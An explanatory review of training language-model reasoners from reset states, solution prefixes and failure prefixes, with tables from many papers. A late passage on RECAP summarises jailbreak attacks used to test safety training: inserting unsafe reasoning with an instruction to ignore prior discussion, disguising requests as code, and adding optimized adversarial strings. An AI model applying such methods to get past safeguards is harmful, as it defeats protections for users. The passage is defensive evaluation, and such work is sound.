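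Setlur and colleagues conclude that back-generalization can be stronger than ordinary transfer between related problems, but the comparison is uneven because the model trained without context had barely learned the league problem and so had little skill to transfer. A fairer test would train that model on the league problem alone until it also reached 63%, then measure its performance on the friendship problem. The problems' initial difficulty is also unclear. The main text reports a pass@32 below 1% for all three problems, while the appendix lists pass@16 values from 0.063 to 0.119, which are consistent with the main text only if they are percentages.

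The model hadn't simply memorized the friendship solution. Training barely raised the probability of that text, and the model gave a higher probability to a differently worded solution that was also correct.

### Competing explanations

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the transfer, and more than one may be right.

| Explanation | What improves | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Stitching | How the model finishes a solution | Openings stay the same, and gains depend on reaching a useful state by chance |
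| Shared representations | Behaviour after all texts that the model treats as similar | Strategies change together with and without a prefix |
| Restating the help | The model's own version of the supplied ideas | Ideas from the prefix become more common without it |
| Backtracking | Choices at earlier points to which an answer returns | Transfer shrinks if the model can't start again |
| Reusable skills | Algebra, case analysis and checking | Unrelated problems improve as well |

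BREAD explains the benefit by stitching, in which the student learns to get from one point in an expert's solution to the next and then joins these short pieces together. A language model almost never reproduces the expert's exact text, so it can join the pieces only if what it learned carries over to similar situations in its own words. Even then, stitching wouldn't change which strategy the model starts with. Answers written without a prefix did shift away from Erdős–Gallai in their early part, which is evidence that stitching isn't the whole explanation, although better endings may still contribute.

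Setlur and colleagues favour an explanation based on shared representations. They suggest that the relevant state is the model's internal representation of a text, which may be similar for many different wordings. Training on rewards earned after a prefix would then also change what the model does in similar situations without one. This explanation fits the linked changes in strategy and the advantage of related problems over unrelated ones. But they present it as speculation, and they infer the similarity from the model's behaviour without measuring its representations.

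Qu and colleagues attribute POPE's transfer to both instruction-following and reasoning. The model can follow an instruction to build on a partial solution that it couldn't have written, and it revisits and reinterprets that solution as it reasons. In one answer from the paper's earlier version, Qwen3-4B restates many facts from the partial solution before continuing. The training update excludes the supplied text but includes this restatement, so when the answer is correct, the model becomes more likely to write the same ideas unaided.

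Restating explains the benefit of hints in the question better than that of prefixes in the answer, because a model given a hint still writes the whole answer itself. Restating also doesn't easily explain why a strategy other than the one in the prefixes became dominant.

Backtracking could explain why training with a prefix also helps without one. Reasoning models often abandon an approach and start again within the same answer. A restart after a failed prefix resembles the beginning of an ordinary answer, so rewarding a successful restart may also improve the model's first attempt. This explanation still requires the model to treat the two situations alike, so the keyword test can't distinguish backtracking from shared representations. A more direct test would be to prevent backtracking during training and see whether the transfer disappears.

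Beliaev emphasizes reusable skills. Completing a partial solution takes much the same algebra and checking as writing a whole one, and training never makes the model imitate the supplied text. Reusable skills can explain gains on new problems, but getting better at algebra wouldn't by itself make a model switch from one theorem to another.

Prefixes might also help by making a model's attempts more varied. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, prefixes from Gemma-2-2B kept the next-token entropy of Qwen2.5-7B higher than ordinary GRPO did, especially early in training. The gains were larger when the model had more attempts at each problem. But disrupting the model's habits in just any way does not seem to be enough, because the unrelated problems in the test by Setlur and colleagues did not help.

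### Which choices in an answer matter

Prefix training never directly updates the start of an answer, so it matters how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning lies there. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* by comparing Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by GRPO. They sampled each answer from the base model, except that wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, they used the trained model's.

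Taking about 4% of the tokens from the trained model recovered 90.5% of its advantage on 120 AIME problems. The table gives pass@1 for each way of generating the answers.

| How the answers were written | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, then the base model's own top choice wherever the models differ | 14.7% |
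| Trained model's choice wherever the models differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The trained model nearly always begins with "Alright", and this word accounted for 35% of the gain. The later choices added 5.2 points, or 56% of the gain. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't have the same effect, so the benefit depends on what the trained model chooses at each point, not just on adding signs of reflection.

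If the gains from prefix training are distributed similarly, a model could get more than half of them without changing how it begins. Many of the later choices, such as whether to check a case, also arise after a prefix, where the update can change them directly. This evidence is indirect, however, because Zhang and colleagues studied a model trained without prefixes. The trained model also made many choices, even though it supplied only 4% of the tokens. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so it supplied about 250 per answer, and each one could change everything that followed.

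### Withdrawing the prefix

The simplest way to reduce the dependence on transfer is to shorten the prefixes to nothing before training ends. The model then generates complete solutions, so behaviour that works only with a prefix stops earning rewards.

AdaPrefix-GRPO withdraws the prefix late in training, but without this step it still achieved about four fifths of its gain over GRPO on held-out problems. The remaining fifth, 3.4 points, is close to the margin of error.

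Beliaev concludes that back-generalization accounts for most of the gain. But the method also shortens prefixes whenever the model succeeds too often, and the easiest fifth of the problems had lost their prefixes by the middle of training. The run without forced prefix removal therefore probably included some problems with no prefix, so its result doesn't measure back-generalization alone.

The prefixes can be withdrawn only once the model can succeed without them. As they disappeared, the success rate in training fell somewhat below 50%, but stayed high enough for most groups to produce an update. Of the problems the model had failed in all 16 attempts before training, it solved about 22% at least once in 16 attempts afterwards.

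### Reweighting towards the original problem

*Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) still gives the model help during training but corrects the update to account for it. The paper argues that methods such as PrefixRL and POPE train the model for a different task from the one it faces in use, and gives a small example of how this can go wrong.

A policy can choose between a shortcut, which always works with guidance and never without it, and a robust method, which works 60% of the time either way. Training only on the guided problem teaches the policy to always take the shortcut, so it always fails on the original problem. Making the original problem a quarter of the training mixture, as PrefixRL does, doesn't prevent this, because the shortcut still gets an average reward of 0.75, compared with 0.6 for the robust method.

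PrefixRL's consistency theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that some policy solves every problem with certainty. The example also assumes that the policy makes the same choice with and without guidance. This is an extreme form of the sharing that makes back-generalization possible, and it shows that harmful behavior can transfer too.

Off-Context GRPO (OC-GRPO) puts part of a solution in the question, lets the model write an answer, and gives each token of the answer the weight

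weight = probability of the token given the original question / probability of the token given the guided question

Both probabilities also depend on the answer so far. The numerator comes from the model being updated, and the denominator from the model that wrote the answer. If guidance made a token much more likely, the weight is small and the token has little effect on the update.

The theory uses the same ratio for a whole answer. If the model succeeds with probability p on the original question and q with guidance, then at the start of an update the average weight is p/q for correct answers and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for wrong ones. With p = 1/1,000 and q = 1/2, this weighting reduces the credit for correct answers to 0.2% of its unweighted value and nearly doubles the penalty for wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues see this as a benefit because the model gets credit only to the extent that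 it could have succeeded without guidance.

However, like the exact weighting of stored traces, this correction makes the average update on hard problems tiny again, as it is in ordinary training. Agrawal and colleagues argue that wrong answers still provide a signal, but the average gradient over wrong answers is tiny too, because nearly every answer to the original question is wrong and the gradients over all answers average to zero.

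The method used in practice is less strict than the exact one because it weights each token separately and clips the update. Suppose guidance makes five tokens of a 500-token answer 100 times as likely and doesn't affect the rest. The exact method would give the whole answer a weight of 10^−10, so the answer would have almost no effect on the update. With separate weights, the other 495 tokens each keep a weight of 1. This makes the update useful on hard problems, but it is no longer an unbiased estimate of the original objective.

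The correction works for hints but not for true resets, where the prefix is part of the answer. The model's continuation then starts in the middle of an argument and makes no sense directly after the original question. An exact weight would also have to include the probability of writing the prefix, which is about 10^−261 in the example at the start of this section.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on problems from the MATH dataset that each model had failed in all 64 attempts. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had 595 such problems. For each problem, they tried revealing five different lengths of a solution and chose the shortest that led to a correct answer in eight attempts. They then trained on the problems both with and without the partial solution. The table gives pass@1 on these training problems and the average over three other problem sets (AIME, Gaokao2023 and OmniMath).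 Agrawal and colleagues obtained the PrefixRL, POPE and BREAD results with their own versions of those methods.

| Method | 7B, training | 7B, tests | 3B, training | 3B, tests | 1.5B, training | 1.5B, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.0% | 27.8% | 1.0% | 23.5% | 1.8% | 17.6% |
| PrefixRL | 4.0% | 28.4% | 4.5% | 23.4% | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| POPE | 6.8% | 30.3% | 6.1% | 24.0% | 2.9% | 17.9% |
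| BREAD | 5.7% | 29.5% | 4.7% | 22.7% | 2.4% | 17.5% |
| OC-GRPO | 6.2% | 31.7% | 1.3% | 25.2% | 2.5% | 19.4% |

OC-GRPO had the best test average at every size. About two thirds of its gain over GRPO with the largest model came from Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese university entrance questions. With 16 attempts per problem, OC-GRPO tied with POPE at 51.4%. The figures for the largest model are averages of three runs, but those for the smaller models are from single runs, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

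Agrawal and colleagues conclude that back-generalization depends on model size, because some guided methods scored below GRPO on the tests with smaller models. But POPE stayed slightly above GRPO at every size. With the 3-billion-parameter model, all three guided methods beat both GRPO and OC-GRPO on the hard training problems. The model therefore transferred what it learned with guidance to the same problems without guidance, but the improvement did not consistently carry over to new problems.

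## Expert states, the learner's own states and failed attempts

Most of the starting states described so far come from successful attempts, such as a human game of Montezuma's Revenge or the first part of a correct solution. PSDP needs such states because its guarantee depends on covering the states a good policy visits. But after training, the policy starts from the beginning and makes its own mistakes, which lead to states no expert visited. Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns from an expert's behaviour, studied this problem long before anyone reset a language model.

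### Mistakes that an expert never has to fix

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a simple controller to copy a person's steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Recording more laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A controller trained to copy it often got stuck right next to an obstacle, where it had no example to copy.

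Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, and each step costs at most 1. Over T steps, its extra cost can be as high as T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the policy makes a mistake in about one episode in ten. The average extra cost would be 0.1 if each mistake affected only one step, but about 5 if the first mistake ruined the rest of the episode.

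The same thing happens when a program labels a sequence, such as the words in a sentence. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) cites a result by Matti Kääriäinen about programs that are given the correct previous label in training but use their own predicted label afterwards. In the worst case, such a program with a 1% error rate in training gets about 29 of 100 labels wrong in use.

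Language models usually learn this way too. In teacher forcing, the trainer supplies the correct text so far and the model predicts the next token. *SEARNN* (2017) describes this as a roll-in with the reference policy, meaning the expert's text determines every state the model trains on.

### Who should produce the roll-in

One remedy is to train on the states the learner itself reaches. SEARN, by Daumé and colleagues, shifts to these states gradually. It starts with a policy that reads the correct labels from the training data. In each round, it trains a classifier on the states that the current policy reaches, then mixes the classifier into the policy with a small weight β. CPI uses the same kind of mixture to move towards a better policy, whereas SEARN uses it to move away from a good policy that won't be available after training.

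The proof for SEARN uses β = 1/T³ and 2T³ ln T rounds, or about 48,000 rounds for a sequence of 20 labels. In practice, Daumé and colleagues choose β by testing on held-out data, because such small steps are rarely necessary.

Ross and colleagues' DAgger is simpler. After a first round of copying the expert, the learner acts by itself, and the expert labels each state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken. The learner then retrains on all the examples collected so far. On the kart track, DAgger's policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a handwriting task, the program could use the previous letter to recognize the next, but a wrong letter changed only a small part of the next input. DAgger raised accuracy there only from 83.6% to 85.5%.

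DAgger's performance falls short of the expert's by roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own states. The factor u is the largest shortfall that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the total shortfall grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

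In DAgger, the learner determines the states and the expert supplies the actions, which is the reverse of resetting to a demonstration. The expert therefore has to be available throughout training, whereas resetting needs only a recorded demonstration and a reward.

*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015; not the DR-PO group) compares the possible combinations of roll-in and roll-out. In one example with three states, action a leads from state 1 to state 2, and action b leads from state 1 to state 3. The reference policy always chooses a, so it never visits state 3, where one action is right and the other is wrong.

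If the reference policy also finishes every episode, b looks as good as a, because the reference would choose correctly in state 3. The learner may then choose b and reach state 3, where it has never trained. If the learner finishes the episodes itself, it can discover that b is risky. But in a variant where the learner can't tell a from b, it still reaches state 3 half the time without having trained there.

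This second failure happens because the algorithm updates only the first action after the roll-in, as PSDP does. PrefixRL updates every token after the prefix, so its learner would also train in state 3 whenever it went there. But a correct prefix still gives the model no practice in recovering from mistakes it might have made in the part that the prefix replaced.

The table gives results for dependency parsing, in which a program links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. The scores are the percentage of words linked correctly. In the last column, the reference policy finishes half of the episodes and the learner finishes the rest, the combination Chang and colleagues recommend.

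| Reference policy | Reference starts, learner finishes | Learner starts and finishes | Learner starts, either finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 88.2 | 86.9 | 90.5 |
| Suboptimal | 81.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Arbitrary actions | 66.7 | 87.5 | 89.4 |

When the reference starts and the learner finishes, the learner is in effect reset to the reference's states. With an optimal reference, this did 1.3 points better than using the learner's own states, although Chang and colleagues write that rolling in with the reference is always bad. With a reference that acted arbitrarily, it did 21 points worse. Expert states therefore helped a learner that finished by itself only when the expert was very good. The best scores in the table combined the learner's own states with some help in finishing.

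### Expert resets without a known reward

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, apply resets to tasks where the learner has expert demonstrations but no reward. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour. A common approach treats this as a game:

minimize over policies π the maximum over reward functions f of J(π_E, f) − J(π, f)

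Here J is the total reward and π_E is the expert. One player looks for a reward function under which the expert does much better than the learner. The other trains the learner to close the gap, so each round contains a whole reinforcement learning problem.

In the worst case, this takes exponentially many steps. Suppose the task is a tree with two branches at each of 20 steps, the expert always goes left, and each reward function rewards a single endpoint. To find the reward in a given round, the learner may have to search more than a million endpoints. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that much of this search is unnecessary. The learner only has to match the expert, so it could compete against policies that visit states similar to the expert's instead of every possible policy.

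Swamy and colleagues avoid the search by resetting the learner to states from the demonstrations. Their first algorithm, MMDP, adapts PSDP by choosing a reward function against the learner at every step. Their second, NRMM, trains a single policy from random points in the demonstrations. Each round needs a number of interactions proportional to T³A²/ε², up to a logarithmic factor, where A is the number of actions.

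The disadvantage is that errors can compound. If ε is now the average training error on expert states, the final loss can be as large as T²ε. This is the earlier PSDP bound in different units, since the total reward here can be as large as T instead of 1.

In a cliff example, a wrong action at the first step sends the learner over the edge, and it then loses 1 per step for the rest of the episode. With T = 100 and a 10% chance of the wrong action, the average loss from the ordinary start is about 10. But if resets are spread evenly over the demonstration, only one episode in 100 begins at the first step, and the learner makes no mistakes in the others. The average training error is then only 0.001 per step, compared with 0.1 if every episode began at the ordinary start. A trainer who looked only at the average could easily miss the mistake.

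Copying the expert's actions has the same worst-case bound, but resets can still do better because the learner sees the consequences of its actions. Suppose an expert walks along the middle of three rows, and the learner only has to stay out of the bottom row. The learner's rule for the second step sometimes moves it down by mistake, and its rules for later steps move it straight ahead. If the learner copies the expert at the first step, it stays in the middle row, and the mistake then puts it in the bottom row for good. MMDP uses roll-outs to find that moving up first is safer, because the same mistake then takes the learner only to the middle row.

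To reduce compounding errors, Swamy and colleagues' FILTER method uses an expert state with probability α and otherwise uses a state that the learner has reached by itself. The loss is at most the smaller of T²ε and Tε_RL, where ε_RL is the error from the ordinary start. However, training on the mixture is not guaranteed to make either error small.

FILTER found good policies faster than standard inverse reinforcement learning in four of five simulated robot tasks, averaged over ten runs. When the robots had to learn to walk or run, α = 0.5 worked better than α = 1. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a robot has to learn to accelerate from rest before it can match the expert's gait. In two large mazes, resetting only to expert states (α = 1) worked best, probably because the main difficulty was finding the way. Swamy and colleagues recommend a higher α for tasks that are harder to explore.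 Gradually reducing α during training was no better than keeping it at 0.5.

### Starting from a model's rare mistakes

For language models, Zhao and colleagues distinguish the purpose of expert states from that of the learner's own states. A prefix from a correct solution makes useful states reachable. A prefix from one of the model's own failed attempts can improve what the model does in states it already reaches, by giving it more practice in situations it gets wrong too rarely to learn from.

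Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, apply this idea to problems that a model nearly always solves. If a model succeeds in 127 of 128 attempts, all 16 attempts in a group succeed 88% of the time, which leaves GRPO with no update. The method makes these problems harder:

1. Sample 128 attempts at each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH dataset, and keep the 2,147 problems with one to seven wrong attempts.
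2. Take one wrong attempt at each problem and cut it at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length.
3. Measure how often the model succeeds from each cut, and keep the prefix with a success rate closest to 50%.
4. Train the model only on these prefixed problems, using a variant of GRPO.

The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The table gives its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, without prefixes. The medium problems come from a harder dataset, and the model initially succeeded in about half of its attempts at them.

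| Training problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| All 7,500 MATH problems | 40.9% |
| 2,147 nearly solved problems | 40.7% |
| 2,147 medium problems | 44.0% |
| 2,147 nearly solved problems with failure prefixes | 44.5% |
| The same prefixed problems and 2,898 harder MATH problems | 42.3% |

Failure prefixes made nearly solved problems about as useful as new problems of medium difficulty. Choosing carefully where to cut each wrong attempt made little difference. Cutting them all in half gave 44.3% and avoided the compute-intensive third step.

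The reason adding the harder MATH problems reduced the gain is less clear. Kim and colleagues suggest the model may have quickly learned to solve many of them, after which these problems contributed little to the updates. The best result therefore came from training with a prefix on every problem, as in DR-PO, where the model could also already begin a solution.

Kim and colleagues also tested recovery directly on 131 problems that every model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They gave each model the first 30% of one of its own attempts, either correct or wrong, and measured how often it reached the right answer.

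| Training | No prefix | Wrong prefix | Correct prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Nearly solved problems | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| Medium problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Failure prefixes, 50% success | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Failure prefixes, cut in half | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

Training on medium problems raised ordinary accuracy about as much as training on failure prefixes did, but left the model slightly worse at recovering from a wrong start. The better recovery therefore seems to come from the failure prefixes rather than from a general improvement in mathematics.

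The method also made the model worse at continuing from a correct prefix, with accuracy about five points below that of the untrained model. Kim and colleagues call this a mild trade-off. It probably arose because every training prefix came from a wrong attempt, so departing from the supplied reasoning usually led to higher reward. Training on a mixture of wrong and correct prefixes might reduce the drop in accuracy, but Kim and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

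Failure prefixes also become outdated as the model improves. Accuracy stopped rising after 600 updates. Collecting new failures from the trained model and continuing training raised peak accuracy from 44.5% to 45.0%, a difference too small to be convincing. DAgger refreshes its states for the same reason, but in every round.

The first step takes 960,000 attempts, and rare failures become harder to find as a model improves. The experiments cover only mathematics and one small model, but the method is meant mainly for much stronger models with few unsolved training problems left.

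### Recovering from another model's reasoning

RECAP, the safety method described earlier, also starts from bad reasoning, but the reasoning comes from another model, so the learner may not need to practise on its own kind of mistakes. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on prefixes from either a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In tests with unsafe reasoning from a third model, both versions answered 99.7% of harmful requests safely, compared with 80.2% after ordinary training.

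For this task, the source of the bad reasoning made little difference. In the kart example, by contrast, the controller needed practice in the positions that its own steering led to. Judging whether reasoning is safe may be a more general skill that the model can apply to text from many sources.

Peng and colleagues also tried to undo the recovery. In one attack, they replaced all the model's reasoning with unsafe text, so it could write only the final answer. In another, they let the model recover, told it to ignore the discussion so far, and inserted the same unsafe reasoning again. The table compares RECAP with ordinary training on the same data for an 8-billion-parameter model. The last two attacks change only the request, one by disguising it as code and the other by adding a string optimized to get past the model's safety training.

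| Attack | Ordinary training, safe answers | RECAP, safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| All reasoning replaced | 70.3% | 98.1% |
| Unsafe reasoning inserted three times | 69.7% | 97.4% |
| Request disguised as code (string version) | 63.1% | 84.8% |
| Optimized text added to the request | 71.0% | 88.1% |

RECAP's training included none of these attacks. The results for changed requests are better evidence about ordinary starts, because the model then writes all its own reasoning. With a 14-billion-parameter model, RECAP made no difference on plain harmful requests, since ordinary training already gave safe answers to 99.0% of them. But when the model continued from unsafe reasoning, RECAP raised the share of safe answers from 80.5% to 98.1%.

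Peng and colleagues expect mathematics to be harder, because many different lines of reasoning can lead to a right or wrong answer, and it isn't obvious which flawed ones are worth practising on. Kim and colleagues' rule of aiming for a 50% success rate is one possible way to choose, although their results with fixed cuts suggest the exact choice may not matter much.

### Branching, resuming and choosing states by progress

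Some methods, such as *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), return to intermediate states to work out which steps of an answer helped, rather than to start training from them in the usual sense. The current model first writes an answer from the prompt. The trainer then returns to the beginning of each reasoning step, has the model complete the answer several times from there, and uses the average reward as the value of that state.

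The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. If two of ten completions starting before a step succeed, and eight of ten starting after it succeed, every token in that step gets an advantage of +0.6. GRPO gives every token in the answer the same advantage.

VinePPO trains only on the original answer and uses the extra completions only to estimate values. It therefore resets the model many times without changing which states it trains on. If the model never reaches a useful state from the prompt, VinePPO doesn't train on that state. The extra completions can still help when an answer fails, because some completions from its middle may succeed and show where it went wrong. If they all fail too, every estimated value is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

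Kazemnejad and colleagues report that VinePPO achieved higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. It also reached the other methods' best scores in as little as a third of the time, though each update took longer. PPO's value network, which VinePPO replaces, was barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps.

Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, resumed unfinished answers during training so that a few very long ones would not delay a whole batch. The trainer limited how many tokens the model could write in one iteration, saved any unfinished answer, and had the updated model continue it in the next. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, for example, three successive versions of the model would each write part of a 20,000-token answer.

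These partial rollouts start from off-policy states, because an older version of the model wrote the earlier text. But the versions are usually similar, so the current model could plausibly have reached much the same states. The trainer also doesn't choose the states to make a problem easier or harder. Partial rollouts save time but do little to solve the exploration problem that most resets address.

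Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy*, choose the learner's own states by how much progress it can make from them. Their system solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. A language model reads the puzzle, and a smaller network then revises a complete draft answer again and again. The method, FOCUS, saves the drafts and measures how much the error falls over the next h revisions. It then resumes training from the draft for which

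log[(error after h revisions + c) / (ρ^h × (error now + c))]

is closest to zero, where c is a small constant. The number ρ sets the target. With ρ = 0.9 and h = 4, the error should fall to about 66% of its current value. If it falls from 10 to 2, the draft is too easy, and if it falls only to 9.5, the draft is too hard. Florensa and colleagues chose starting states of medium difficulty by how often the robot succeeded, whereas FOCUS can use partial progress on a puzzle that the system hasn't yet solved.

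FOCUS restores the smaller network's memory along with the draft, because the next revision depends on both. It also continues to train from the ordinary start. FOCUS has the starting states of a reset method, but its update is supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, because it trains the system towards the known correct answer instead of using a reward.

With Qwen3-1.7B as the language model, FOCUS solved 64.4% of very hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 7.2% for a version trained only on the final answer after repeated revisions. In mazes, the figures were 91.1% and 86.0%. FOCUS also learned from the predictions of a separate puzzle-solving network, so the choice of states may not account for the whole gain. Each result comes from a single run, although FOCUS did better with all five language models tested.

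Chen and colleagues then removed the smaller network and tested whether the language model itself had improved at mathematics and at predicting what code does. Qwen3-1.7B's average score on four tests rose from 58.4% to 60.4% after Sudoku training. The other four models' averages changed by less than a point after either kind of puzzle training, and sometimes fell.
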